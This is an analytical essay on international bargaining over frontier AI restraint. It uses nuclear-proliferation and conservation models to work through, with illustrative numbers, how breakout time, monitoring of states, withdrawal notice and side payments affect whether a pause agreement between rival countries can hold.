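A state that wants payment for restraint has to convince its rival that it will build if nobody pays and that it will stop if somebody does. The political scientist Volpe argues in *Threatening Proliferation* (2018) that the threat undermines the assurance. Each technical step toward a bomb makes it easier to believe that the state will build one and harder for the state to promise convincingly that it will stop.

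A state can make its promise more convincing by accepting limits on its breakout capacity, bringing in a third party as mediator or taking other steps to build confidence. A state with more latency has to do more of this, and mature nuclear programmes are hard to redirect. In the running example, any burden that lasts as long as the agreement, such as intrusive inspection, adds its full cost to both the participation price and the compliance price.

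In *Atomic Leverage*, Volpe (2017) concludes that there is a "sweet spot" for latency. With too little, the threat puts too little pressure on the rival, and with too much, reassurance is too burdensome relative to the concessions. From studies of South Korea, Japan and North Korea, he places the sweet spot around the point at which a country becomes able to produce fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium needed for a bomb. North Korea was more willing to give assurances in 1994 than in 2007, when it was reluctant to disable its more advanced programme.

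States that have passed the sweet spot can still make a deal, but on worse terms. Volpe thinks Iran, for example, could reassure its opponents by accepting large sacrifices at the start for modest rewards. He also quotes a 1975 CIA prediction that states would "exploit their threshold positions, as much or more than their actual capabilities".

Volpe's theory and Bas and Coe's measure different things. Volpe looks at what a state gains from a deal after subtracting what it gives up to reassure others, while Bas and Coe look at when a deal can happen and how generous it must be. Volpe can therefore find the best bargaining position in the middle, where Bas and Coe expect few deals, without contradicting them. A late deal could bring a larger payment and still leave the state with a smaller net gain. It is also unclear whether a country that has just begun to reprocess plutonium belongs in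 Bas and Coe's middle period or their late one, and the answer may depend on what its rivals believe.

The sweet spot is harder to find in AI because chips, staff and model weights accumulate gradually, whereas a country either can or can't produce fissile material. The nearest equivalent might be the point when a country has its first cluster of chips large enough for a frontier training run but has not yet trained a frontier model. The leading states are well past that point. To be believed, they might have to offer a sacrifice as large as deleting the weights of their best models.

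### Coming back for more

A renouncing state that keeps its latency can return a year later and demand a higher payment by threatening to build. By Spaniel's logic, this threat is empty if the state already receives more than it would gain by building. Suppose a state with a breakout time of twelve months receives 78.0, the least for which it would sign. Its compliance price is only 56.8, so its rival can safely refuse a demand for 90.

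The demand becomes credible if the state's capacity grows. If a leaked training method cut the breakout time to six months, the compliance price would rise to 83.7 and the state could plausibly insist on another 5.7. The state could also shorten the breakout time itself, by buying chips and hiring engineers for work that the agreement permits. Repeated demands are therefore a larger danger when the agreement fixes the payment but doesn't limit capacity.

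Paying everything at once has the same problem, since the state can keep the money and repeat its threat. Schwarz and Sonin, in *A Theory of Brinkmanship Conflicts and Commitments*, study an aggressor who demands concessions by threatening war when neither side can make binding commitments. They find that a continuous stream of transfers appeases the aggressor better than a lump sum, and can make a lasting peace possible even if the transfers shift the balance of power, as compensation in chips would. This holds when both parties care only about average outcomes. If they dislike risk, a self-enforcing agreement may be impossible.

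### When the owner is holding back anyway

A rival can also make the opposite mistake and pay too late. Harstad (2013), in *The Market for Conservation and Other Hostages*, asks why rich countries buy so little protection for tropical forests that they value more highly than the loggers do. He answers that, unlike a car, which people have to buy to enjoy, a standing forest already gives those who want it preserved what they want until the owner cuts it down.

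In each period of Harstad's model, the buyer first decides whether to buy the forest at a price P. If he doesn't, the owner decides whether to cut it, which earns her C and causes the buyer a loss of E. The game ends when he buys or she cuts. If the buyer were certain to buy soon, the owner would wait for the money, so he would have no need to pay yet. If the owner were certain to cut, the buyer would hurry to buy, so she would do better to wait. In equilibrium, each therefore acts with some probability in every period.

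With a discount factor δ, which is what a payment next period is worth relative to the same payment now, and no cost to the buyer of guarding the forest, the probabilities are:

Chance of buying = C / (P − C) × (1 − δ) / δ

Chance of cutting = (1 − δ)P / (E − δP)

Suppose C is 50, P is 80, E is 120 and δ is 0.9, with each period a year. Each year, the buyer then has about a 19% chance of buying, and the owner has about a 17% chance of cutting. The forest ends up cut 42% of the time, even though the buyer loses more than twice what the owner gains.

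The result gives the owner a bad incentive to build roads and logging capacity, and no incentive to make the forest more valuable to conserve. If cutting becomes worth 60 instead of 50 and the price stays the same, the buyer's yearly chance of buying rises from 19% to 33%. Harstad recalls the legend of the woman who offered the last king of Rome nine books of prophecy and had to burn six before he paid the original price for the remaining three.

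A renouncing state would be in the owner's position. A country that has no frontier programme, or has quietly decided against one, gives its rivals little reason to pay. It can get their attention by buying chips, hiring researchers and announcing a large training run. Those steps increase its latency before negotiations start, which raises the compliance price.

Benson and Wen (2010), in *A Bargaining Model of Nuclear Weapons Development and Disarmament*, find a similar circular problem in nuclear bargaining. In their model, a government may arm in secret, and its rival can attack or offer payment for verified disarmament. If the rival were sure to pay, the government could save the cost of arming and still collect the money. But if the rival were sure that the government had not armed, it would offer nothing. Always arming to extort a payment therefore can't be a stable strategy, and the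 rival makes concessions only when it is unsure whether the government has armed. Ambiguity may help a state before it signs an AI agreement, but it would do harm afterwards, when the rival is paying for certainty.

An AI promise would resemble a lease more than a sale, because the rival can't take possession of another country's engineers and guard them. But Harstad finds that leasing doesn't remove the delay, because a buyer also hesitates to lease what the owner is conserving for free. The later published version, *The market for conservation and other hostages* (Harstad, 2016), concludes that leasing does better than selling only if the value of cutting and the buyer's cost of protection are both large. Both would probably be large for frontier AI.

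In Harstad's model, the buyer delays only because he can avoid the owner. If he had to negotiate, the two would agree immediately. Regular talks between the United States and China could therefore help a little, although neither government has to discuss compensation at them.

A lower price would also end the delay. In the example, if the price were between 50 and 55.6, the owner would gain too little by waiting another year. Her threat to cut at once would be credible, and the buyer would pay immediately. Spaniel's declining state pays promptly for much the same reason. Its offer leaves the rising state no better off than building would, so a single missed payment would make building the better choice. But when a payment only just matches the value of building, even a slight fall in the renouncing state's breakout time would raise its compliance price above what it was receiving.

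## What retained capacity costs rivals in response time and monitoring

If the renouncing state can break out quickly, its rival has less time to react and has to watch it more closely. Both problems lower the amount the rival will pay for the promise.

### The response window

The response window is the time a rival has to detect a breakout and act before the breakout succeeds. It can't be longer than the breakout time, and any delay by the rival uses up part of it. Suppose a state can break out in six months. If its rival takes three months to notice and two more to restart its own programme, it has one month to spare.

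*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) cites a 1989 US government assessment of how to verify START, the treaty to limit American and Soviet strategic nuclear weapons. The assessment treated collecting information, judging whether cheating mattered strategically, and taking countermeasures in time as separate tasks. A satellite photograph of an undeclared data centre would help only with collecting information.

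Some breakouts need no detection, because a government can announce that it is leaving a treaty and resume work. MIRI accepts in its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), that methods for catching covert violations do not prevent overt ones. Many treaties therefore require notice of withdrawal, which gives the other parties time to respond. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires ninety days.

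Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, proposes that members of an AI agreement give four months' notice before withdrawing, a period chosen to protect the member that wants to leave. Finke imagines a country outside the agreement that gets enough chips for a training run at the permitted limit and starts to build a data centre for them. The fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre is about four months, so a member that gave notice when construction began could resume at about the time the outsider was ready. Four months is fairly short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile in a sample of 86. The warning is useful to the members that stay only if they could also restart within four months, and they get no warning if a state breaks out in secret.

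### Catching up with a paused leader

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks how the response window changes while an agreement is in force. Gan considers two countries, a leader and a follower, that pause frontier development for 36 months, though either can resume in secret. The leader roughly corresponds to the rival and the follower to the renouncing state, except that both renounce and neither pays the other.

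The follower starts six months behind. It advances through its own research and through diffusion, or learning from the leader's methods and models. In Gan's calibration, diffusion closes about 10.6% of the gap each month and accounts for 81% of the follower's progress at the start. If the leader stops and the follower doesn't, there is less left to copy as the gap narrows, so the follower has to close the last part mostly through its own research and needs 12 months to catch up.

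A simplified version, in which the follower's own research runs at a constant speed a, shows where this comes from. If G is the gap and diffusion closes a share δ of it each month, the follower catches up after

T = ln(1 + δG/a) / δ

months. The ratio δG/a compares diffusion with the follower's own research at the moment the leader stops. For a six-month lead to take 12 months to close, that ratio has to be about 3.9, so diffusion would supply roughly 80% of the follower's initial progress.

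Gan's figures for the American lead over China and the catch-up time come from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals by AI Futures Project, the group behind Plan A. The proposals put the lead at four to eight months and estimate that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Finke, using a separate source, assumes a lead of about seven months. The 81% follows from the catch-up time, which is a judgment that nobody has measured.

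During the pause, both countries' models stay the same, but their stocks of chips keep growing. Gan assumes compute doubles every six months. Research has diminishing returns to compute, so the follower's own research would double in speed only every twelve months. A follower that broke out two years into the pause would do its own research four times as fast as one that broke out on the first day.

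The follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months to 8.61 months after one year and 5.74 after two. It roughly halves, instead of falling to a quarter, because diffusion is no faster than before. The follower's latency has grown even though the gap between the two countries' models hasn't changed, so inspectors who compared only the models would miss it.

An inspection standard that is good enough on the first day can therefore become useless. Suppose the parties agree that inspectors must find any secret programme within a year. If the follower breaks out at month 12 and the inspectors find the programme ten months later, they have met the standard, but the follower overtook the leader more than a month before they found it.

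### Four payoffs

Gan gives both countries the same four payoffs to test whether they would keep such an agreement. Surviving is worth 1 to a country and strategic control is worth another 4, which the two split evenly unless only one advances. The chance of a catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Developing frontier AI lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2.

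| Outcome for a country | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries pause | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| It advances while the other waits | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both countries advance | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while the other advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing, no matter what the other does. It gets 3.2 instead of 2.5 if the other pauses, and 1.0 instead of 0.6 if the other advances. Both therefore advance and get 1.0 each, although each would get 2.5 if both paused.

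Monitoring can change this by making a secret advance risky. Let m be the monthly rate at which inspectors would find a secret programme, and let w be the response window in months. The programme stays undetected throughout the window with probability exp(−mw). The running example has the same form, with a rate of 0.05 a month. If inspectors find the programme in time, the other country restarts its own development and the cheating country gets 1.0 instead of 3.2. The threat to restart is believable because the other country gets 1.0 from racing and only 0.6 from waiting.

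A country will keep its promise if cheating pays no more than complying:

3.2 × exp(−mw) + 1.0 × (1 − exp(−mw)) ≤ 2.5

This gives m ≥ ln(2.2/1.5) / w, or about 0.383 / w. Halving the response window doubles the monitoring needed.

The monitoring doesn't have to be very good to make cheating a bad choice. With a 12-month window, the monthly detection rate m has to be 0.0319. At that rate, inspectors would take 31 months on average to find a secret programme and would have about a 32% chance of finding it within the window.

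This level of monitoring is much less reassuring to a rival that doubts the other side will conclude that cheating isn't worthwhile. A state that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. By the same formula, reducing its chance of success to 10% would take about six times as much monitoring, which is more than either country in Gan's example would pay for.

### The critical window

Monitoring at a rate of m findings a month lowers each country's payoff by 27m. Cooperation otherwise raises that payoff from 1.0 to 2.5, so a country will accept at most 1.5/27 = 0.0556 findings a month. The monitoring needed to deter cheating reaches this limit when the response window is 0.383/0.0556 = 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window. If the window is shorter, monitoring could still deter cheating, but the countries would rather race than accept it.

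| Months into the pause | Follower's window (months) | Monitoring needed (findings a month) | Cost to each country (limit 1.5) | Agreement possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 1.80 | No |

Cooperation can be sustained through month 18.9 of the five-year pause planned under Plan A. By month 24, each country's payoff net of monitoring would be 0.699, less than the 1.0 it would get by racing. Even before month 18.9, cooperation is possible but not guaranteed, because in Gan's game it is also rational for each country to race if it expects the other to.

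The date depends heavily on the cost of monitoring. Halving the cost keeps cooperation supportable through month 31.8, by which point too little of the pause remains for a breakout to succeed before the scheduled restart. Doubling it rules out an agreement from the first day. If compute doubled every three months instead of six, the date would be month 10.9.

The countries could also make cooperation more valuable. If the agreement required the follower to match the leader's safety research, and inspectors could verify that it did, the pause would be safer for both. Gan estimates that this would extend cooperation to month 25.5. The follower could still break out just as quickly, but it would lose more by doing so.

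### What Gan assumes

Month 18.9 is an illustration and would be a poor basis for setting a treaty's length. Gan chose the values of survival and control without evidence, and also chose the catastrophe risks in the payoff table, the development costs and the monitoring cost of 27. The growth rate of compute is an assumption too.

The risks in the table are also much milder than those in the scenario from which Gan took the catch-up times. In that scenario, a race from the start of the pause carries an 80% chance of catastrophe, while a completed 36-month pause carries 2.3%. The danger of a race at first makes agreement impossible, because a leader that discovered a breakout would rather let the follower overtake it than start a race that would probably kill everyone, and the follower knows this. The threat to restart becomes credible only after 6.1 months of safety research have made a race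 more survivable, and cooperation can then be sustained only until month 10.4.

Gan also assumes that the leader loses its strategic position once the follower passes the frozen frontier. But in the same calibration, a leader that waited out the full 36 months would still be the first to reach AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, at month 39.6, because the follower would have nobody left to learn from. A breakout is therefore decisive only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because the follower could use it for a crippling cyberattack.

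The finding that breakout time shrinks is more certain than the date. If research capacity grows while the frontier stands still, a later breakout takes less time, whatever values the two governments hold. An agreement to freeze the number of chips as well as the models would remove the cause of the shrinking window in Gan's model, although a leaked training method could still shorten the window.

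### Near equals

Gan's follower does little research of its own. Its own work advances it only as fast as 1.7% of the leader's compute would, and the rest of its progress comes from the leader. This would be a poor description of China if Chinese laboratories could make much progress without American models to learn from.

A more self-reliant follower leaves the leader less time to respond, because its research doesn't slow down as the gap closes. A follower six months behind that got 41% of its initial progress from diffusion, instead of 81%, could catch up in 7.6 months at the start of the pause, and cooperation would be supportable only through month 2.5. A follower with as much compute as the leader and nothing to copy would catch up in 4.4 months. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example, and neither country would pay for that. An agreement between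 them could start only if monitoring were much cheaper. At half the cost, for instance, the critical window is 3.45 months.

Gan also calculates how far ahead a leader would have to be for an agreement to start at the original monitoring cost, if the follower learned nothing from the leader. The leader would need to be 11.6 months ahead of a follower with equal compute, 7.3 months ahead of one with half as much, and 4.9 months ahead of one with a quarter. Estimates of the American lead over China run from four to eight months, so whether that lead is long enough depends on how much compute China has and how much it would learn from American models.

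If the two countries have equally capable models, a secret advance immediately puts the cheating country ahead, so there is no window by the earlier definition. Gan instead asks how large a lead would be decisive. If gaining a decisive lead took 12 months of full-speed progress, cooperation could be sustained until month 12.4. If it took nine months, cooperation could last only until month 5.7, and if it took six, cooperation could never begin.

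Unequal prospects in a race also undermine cooperation. If the leader expected 55% of the control in an open race instead of half, the follower would get less from cooperating, because Gan divides control under the agreement in the same proportions. A successful breakout would then tempt the follower more, and cooperation would end at month 10.8. A payment might solve this kind of problem.

### Adding a payment

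In Gan's model, neither country pays the other. This section keeps Gan's numbers but adds a payment, b, which the leader makes to the follower only if both countries comply. Mutual compliance is then worth 2.5 + b to the follower and 2.5 − b to the leader, while the other payoffs stay the same.

At month 24 the follower's window is 5.74 months and Gan sets the leader's at 12. An agreement is possible if the larger of

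ln(2.2 / (1.5 + b)) / 5.74 and ln(2.2 / (1.5 − b)) / 12

is at most (1.5 − b) / 27. The two logarithmic terms are the monitoring needed to deter the follower and the leader, and the limit is the most monitoring the leader will pay for. The follower would pay for more, since it receives b.

| Payment b | To deter the follower | To deter the leader | Most the leader will accept | Agreement possible? |
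|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0667 | 0.0319 | 0.0556 | No |
| 0.1 | 0.0555 | 0.0377 | 0.0519 | No |
| 0.2 | 0.0449 | 0.0438 | 0.0481 | Yes |
| 0.3 | 0.0350 | 0.0505 | 0.0444 | No |

The condition holds for payments between about 0.15 and 0.24, or between 10% and 16% of what each country gains from cooperating. A smaller payment leaves the follower so tempted to break out that the monitoring needed to stop it costs more than the leader will spend. A larger payment leaves the leader with so little to gain from the pause that it would refuse an agreement with enough monitoring to stop it from cheating, and would cheat under one with less.

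A payment in the right range saves the leader more than it costs. Paying 0.2 cuts the cost of the necessary monitoring by about 0.59 for each country, because the follower has more to lose. The leader ends up with 1.09, compared with 0.70 from an equally well-policed pause without a payment and 1.0 from a race. The follower gets 1.49. Based on interpolation between the catch-up times that Gan reports, payments of this kind could keep an agreement possible until about month 27 or 28.

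At the start of the pause, however, a payment would do harm. The two windows are equal then, so anything that made the follower easier to deter would make the leader harder to deter, and by a larger amount. A payment becomes useful as the follower's window shrinks, which is one argument for adjusting payments as breakout time changes.

The follower also has to lose the payment, b, if it breaks out, even if nobody catches it in time. The calculation assumes this, and it would hold if the leader paid at the end of the period, when a successful breakout would be obvious. If the follower kept being paid until inspectors found its programme, it would be paid as much for undetected cheating as for compliance, and no value of b would make the agreement work at month 24.

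The result depends most heavily on the leader's 12-month window, which Gan assumes rather than derives. A payment can save the agreement at month 24 only if that window is at least about 9.8 months. But the leader's compute is growing too, so its secret programme would also speed up. In the two versions where Gan lets the leader's window shrink, it falls to 3.86 or 6.52 months by month 24, and no payment can satisfy both sides. If both countries are hard to deter, a payment only shifts the temptation to break the agreement from the country that receives it to the country that pays.

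### When the other side can respond at once

Gan's follower becomes more dangerous as its unused compute grows. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, come close to the opposite view, that unused capacity on both sides can sustain an agreement. They study AI chips fitted with a secure processor that can prove to outsiders what the chip has done or block forbidden work.

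An agreement could use these processors only for verification, which leaves each country physically able to break its promises, or it could have the chips enforce the rules, so that no country could lift the limits alone. Aarne and Petrie argue that an agreement is most stable when a country gains least from defecting first. Verification probably does better on that test, even though enforcement looks safer, because each side can drop its own restraint as soon as it finds out that the other has broken the agreement. Under enforcement, if one side secretly learns how to unlock its chips, the other may need a long time to unlock its own.

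They put this in a simple condition. Let the value of keeping the agreement be 1, and let W be the value of winning the race. Losing the race and suffering a catastrophe both count as zero. If d is the chance of a catastrophe in a race and f is the chance that the first defector wins otherwise, each side will keep the agreement as long as

W × (1 − d) × f < 1

With the value of winning, W, at 1.5 and d at 10%, the agreement is stable if the first defector's chance of winning is below 74%. In a race between equals with no head start, each side would have a 50% chance, which leaves a fair amount of room for late detection. Aarne and Petrie note that the result is sensitive to W. If W were 2, the limit would fall to about 56%, and even a small head start could make the agreement unstable.

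*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) gives some support to the emphasis on head starts. It models two firms that choose how fast to develop AI, where the danger grows as they get further ahead of safety research. Mutual restraint is harder to sustain when a firm can hide new capabilities for a fixed time before deploying them, and a longer delay lets a firm that cheats build a larger lead before its competitor reacts. Fudenberg and Koh wrote about companies but think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

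This argument and Gan's disagree less than they seem to, because they concern different countries' retained capacity. The renouncing state's capacity determines how long the response window is, and the rival's own capacity determines how much of that window it needs to respond. Gan's main example assumes the leader can restart instantly. If the leader needed one month to restart, cooperation would end at month 14.8 instead of 18.9, and if it needed two, at month 10.9. So a rival that also pauses should want to keep its chips powered and its engineers employed, since each month of delay in restarting shortens the agreement by about four months.

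Readiness on both sides makes a failed agreement more dangerous. Aarne and Petrie warn that the unrestricted compute left under a verification agreement could lead to an extremely fast and dangerous race. The research group Forethought raises the same concern about Plan A, under which compute would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* estimates that a collapse in 2033 would make the period of runaway AI progress about 25 times faster, and a collapse in 2040 about 600 times faster. Progress that would have taken a year could take two weeks after a 2033 collapse, or less than a day after a 2040 collapse.

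Aarne and Petrie suggest that this extra danger may itself discourage defection, but they assume the injured side is sure to retaliate. In Gan's harsher scenario, the leader prefers to wait because the race is too dangerous, so the follower can cheat without fear of retaliation. Much of the difference comes from the value assigned to losing. Aarne and Petrie count defeat as no better than catastrophe, so a country has nothing to lose by retaliating. They admit that real governments would probably rather lose to another country than be destroyed by AI. This makes immediate retaliation less certain than their condition suggests.

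They also expect concessions to flow from the laggard to the leader. If the leading country is reluctant to join because it would probably win a race, the laggard could offer it something to make joining more attractive. In the payment extension, the leader pays because by month 24 the follower is harder to deter than the leader. Which country should pay depends on which is closer to walking away, and that can't be determined from a country's lead alone.

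### The rival's ceiling

A rival's ceiling is the most it will pay for a renunciation that leaves a given amount of latency. In the running example, suppose a complete renunciation, which leaves no latency, would be worth 155 to the rival. This is more than the 100 the renouncing state gives up, because the rival escapes both the competition and the dangers of a race.

Suppose also that a successful breakout would cost the rival 400. That is far more than the 160 the renouncing state would gain from it. The rival could lose its lead, its security and much of its bargaining power while it was holding back, and it would share the risk of an accident in a hurried programme. With the same 25% chance of an attempt and the same chance of success s as before, the expected loss is 0.25 × 400 × s, so:

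Rival's ceiling = 155 − 100s

| Breakout time | Chance of success | Expected loss | Rival's ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 74% | 74.1 | 80.9 |
| 12 months | 55% | 54.9 | 100.1 |
| 24 months | 30% | 30.1 | 124.9 |
| No latency | 0% | 0 | 155 |

A rival would therefore pay about half as much for the promise of a state that could resume in six months as for a complete renunciation. It would pay at most 55 for the promise of a state that could resume overnight. These figures, like the earlier ones, are illustrative, and they depend strongly on what a breakout would cost the rival. With a breakout time of six months, the ceiling on payment would be 118.0 if a successful breakout cost the rival 200 and 43.9 if it cost 600.

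The two governments may also disagree about the 25%, the likelihood of a breakout. The figure assumes that the payment is at least the compliance price, so that the state resumes only if the deal breaks down for some other reason. A rival that paid less should expect a breakout attempt sooner and lower its ceiling.

The ceiling has to cover the cost of monitoring as well as the payment. If inspections cost the rival 10, it can offer a state with a six-month breakout time at most 70.9. Better monitoring can pay for itself because a breakout's chance of success depends on the breakout time multiplied by the rate at which the rival finds and stops breakouts. Doubling that rate from 0.05 to 0.10 a month protects the rival as much as doubling the breakout time. The higher rate raises the ceiling by 19.2 for a breakout time of six months, 24.8 for twelve and 21.0 for twenty-four, so the rival should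 be willing to spend up to those amounts on the improvement.

The same improvement would be worth only 4.6 against a state that could break out in one month, since even good inspectors would rarely find anything in time. Better monitoring would also be worth little against a state that needed many years, because the rival would probably catch it anyway. With these numbers, doubling the rate is worth most when breakout takes about fourteen months.

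Closer monitoring also changes what the renouncing state will accept. At a breakout time of six months, doubling the monitoring rate lowers the compliance price from 83.7 to 56.8, because cheating is more likely to fail. But it also makes the state's latency less valuable, which raises the participation price from 70.4 to 78.0.

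## Which combinations of capacity and payment both sides accept

A deal needs a payment high enough for the renouncing state and low enough for its rival. In the running example, both limits depend on s, the chance that a breakout succeeds. The state will sign only if the payment is at least the participation price, 100 − 40s, and will comply only if it is at least the compliance price, 140s − 20. The required payment is therefore the higher of these two prices. The most the rival will pay, its ceiling, is 155 − 100s, and the joint gain is that ceiling minus the required payment.

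| Breakout time | Participation price | Compliance price | Required payment | Rival's ceiling | Joint gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 70.4 | 83.7 | 83.7 | 80.9 | −2.8 |
| 12 months | 78.0 | 56.8 | 78.0 | 100.1 | 22.1 |
| 24 months | 88.0 | 22.2 | 88.0 | 124.9 | 36.9 |
| No latency | 100 | 0 | 100 | 155 | 55 |

These numbers are as illustrative as the ones behind them, but the pattern would survive a fair amount of change in them.

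### The cheapest deal and the best one

The payment must be large enough both to get a state to sign and to keep it compliant afterward. As breakout time gets longer, getting the state to sign takes more money and keeping it compliant takes less, so the required payment falls and then rises. It is lowest in the example, at 73.3, when the two amounts are equal. This happens when s is two-thirds, which corresponds to a breakout time of about 8.1 months.

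Below about 6.3 months, no deal is acceptable to both sides. At six months, the two countries would together be about 10.5 better off if the state signed and kept its promise. But getting the state to keep its promise requires a payment 13.3 higher than getting it to sign, and a rival that paid the extra would be worse off than with no deal.

A harsher penalty could make the six-month deal acceptable to both sides. If the penalty for a failed breakout were 100 instead of 20, the rival could get both a signature and compliance for 70.4. Doubling the rate at which the rival finds and stops breakouts would also work, because it would give the six-month deal the same values as the twelve-month row of the table. The deal would then be worth making if the extra inspections cost less than 22.1.

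The cheapest deal is also fragile. If a state that receives 73.3 finds that its breakout time has dropped by a month, its compliance price rises to 78.1 and the state does better by cheating. If breakout time shrank at the pace in Gan's main example, it would fall from 8.1 to 6.3 months in about seven months, and after that no payment would be acceptable to both sides.

The deal with the lowest payment, at 8.1 months, has a joint gain of only 15. Removing the rest of the state's latency would raise the required payment by 26.7 but reduce the rival's expected losses by 66.7, so the joint gain is largest when the state keeps none.

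### When to buy latency out

The rival's expected loss from latency is 100s, and latency is worth 40s to the state that holds it. At twelve months, these amounts are 54.9 and 22.0. Both countries are better off if the holder gives up its remaining capacity for an extra payment between those two amounts. In general, the rival should buy out latency when its expected loss is greater than latency's value to the holder, and leave it in place when the loss is smaller.

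The reverse would hold if the rival lost 100 instead of 400 from a successful breakout. Its expected loss from latency would then be only 25s. The joint gain would be 63.2 with a breakout time of twelve months and 55 with no latency, so a rival that insisted on full removal would pay 22.0 to avoid an expected loss of 13.7.

If the rival lost 160 from a breakout, the same amount the state gained, latency would give the state 40s and take 40s from the rival. The joint gain would then be 55 at any breakout time above 8.1 months. Both countries would be equally well off whether the state kept a twelve-month breakout capacity or gave it up for an additional payment of 22.0. This holds only while the participation price sets the payment. At shorter breakout times, the compliance price sets it instead, and more latency makes the deal harder to keep.

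The rule is an application of the Coase theorem. In Harstad's summary, if property rights are well defined and bargaining costs nothing, the outcome is efficient and doesn't depend on who held the rights at the start. An agreement could instead begin by banning all latency and let the state buy permission to keep some. The state would offer at most 22.0 for a twelve-month capacity and the rival would want at least 54.9, so the state would end up with no latency from either starting point, but it would be paid for going without only if it started with the right to keep it.

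Economists disagree about how far the theorem applies to real bargains. Deryugina, Moore and Tol (2021) found six textbooks that treat it as a curiosity of little practical value and eight that take a different view. Another textbook they cite objects that an apparently voluntary trade may be coerced. That objection has some force here, since a state that sells its latency under threat of attack may accept much less than that latency is worth to it.

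### How the two sides divide the gain

The table gives a range of possible payments. With a breakout time of twelve months, both sides would accept anything from 78.0 to 100.1. The mathematician John Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, proposed a way to pick one point in such a range. He assumed two rational bargainers who are equally skilled and know each other's preferences, and he set three conditions on the result:

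- No other available deal would be better for both bargainers.
- If their positions are symmetrical, they gain equally.
- Ruling out deals they would not have chosen anyway makes no difference.

Only one rule meets all three. The bargainers choose the deal that maximises the product of their gains over having no deal. If they can also pay each other in money, and a unit of it is worth the same to both, this means choosing the deal with the largest joint gain and splitting that gain evenly.

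If the two sides split the gains evenly, a breakout time of twelve months gives a payment of 89.1 and each side gains 11.0. With no latency, the payment is 127.5 and each side gains 27.5. The renouncing state would therefore be willing to give up its last chips and model weights if it expected to receive half of what its rival gained from that.

The state may get less than half of the gain. In a version of Nash's rule that Harstad uses, the seller's share of the gain reflects its bargaining power. For full removal, a 20% share means a payment of 111 and an 80% share means 144. In the bargaining model of Spaniel (2019), the paying side offers only what the weapons programme is worth. In the running example, that would mean a payment of exactly 100 for full removal, and the state would gain nothing by signing.

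A state in that weak position has a reason to keep some latency. With a breakout time of 6.3 months, the rival has to pay 82.1 to get the state to comply, though 70.8 would be enough to get it to sign. The state therefore ends up 11.3 better off than with no deal, however poorly it bargains. If it expects less than about a fifth of the gain from full removal, it would prefer this arrangement, but the rival gains nothing from it and would want the capacity removed. This is perhaps the example's closest equivalent to the "sweet spot" that Volpe finds in nuclear bargaining, where a limited capacity earns a state more than a larger one would.

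### When the rival can't pay enough

If the rival can raise only 80, it can afford the twelve-month package, which costs 78.0, but not full removal, which costs at least 100. A payment of 80 is enough for any breakout time between 6.7 and 13.9 months. With less than 73.3, the rival could not afford any deal.

Nash used an example of two people, Bill and Jack, swapping belongings to show how a lack of money affects a bargain. In the best barter, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in return for a pen, a toy and a knife. The ball is worth 2 to Bill and only 1 to Jack, but Bill gives it up because he has no other way to compensate Jack enough. With cash, he would keep the ball and pay Jack the difference, which would raise their total gain from 17 to 18.

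A rival that can't afford to compensate the state fully in money can make up the difference by letting it keep more capacity, even though that capacity harms the rival more than it benefits the state. If the rival has a budget of 80, Nash's rule gives a payment of 80 and a breakout time of 9.4 months. The state gains 5 and the rival 12.5, for a total of 17.5, compared with 55 if the rival had enough money. If the rival had all the bargaining power, it would still pay 80 but would insist on a breakout time of 13.9 months, so it would gain 25 and the state would gain nothing. The rival might ease its budget limit by offering compensation that costs its treasury little, such as access to models that companies already run.

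Political damage can limit a payment in the same way, since voters and legislators may resent public money going to a foreign competitor. The effect depends on whether the resentment grows with the sum. Suppose every unit paid costs the rival's government 1.5 once the political damage is included. Full removal then costs at least 150, just under the 155 it is worth, while the 24-month package costs at least 131.9 and is worth only 124.9. If the surcharge is the same on every unit, only deals for near-complete removal are worth making.

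Retained capacity becomes attractive if the rival government can pay the first 80 units without controversy but would face a scandal over any more. Each extra unit spent on buying out latency saves the rival 2.5 in expected losses, so it should stop at 80 only if each further unit costs it more than 2.5, counting the political damage. A hard cap set by a legislature limits payment in the same way as running out of money.

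The United States faced such a cap under its 1994 Agreed Framework with North Korea. North Korea froze its nuclear programme in exchange for two reactors and 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil a year. A consortium, the Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO), was to supply both. Secretary of State Warren Christopher told Congress in 1995 that he expected the American share to be $20 million to $30 million a year. At a later hearing, published by the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations as *KEDO and the Korean Agreed Nuclear Framework* (1998), the subcommittee's chairman remembered this as a promise never to exceed $30 million.

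The consortium was then tens of millions of dollars in debt and had delivered only 152,000 tons of that year's oil. North Korea had begun maintenance on its closed plutonium separation plant. The shortfall was trivial for the United States, but Congress had already granted everything the administration had asked for, and some members resented the debt, so officials had been slow to ask for more.

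### Several payers

KEDO was also short of money because other countries gave less than Washington had hoped. If several rivals fear the same breakout, they all benefit when one of them pays to prevent it.

Suppose the state in the running example has a breakout time of twelve months, and two rivals share the losses from its latency equally. Each loses 27.4, and buying out the latency costs 22.0. A rival gains about 5.5 if it pays alone and 27.4 if the other pays, so each would rather wait. With four rivals, each loses only 13.7, so none would pay 22.0 alone, even though together they lose 54.9.

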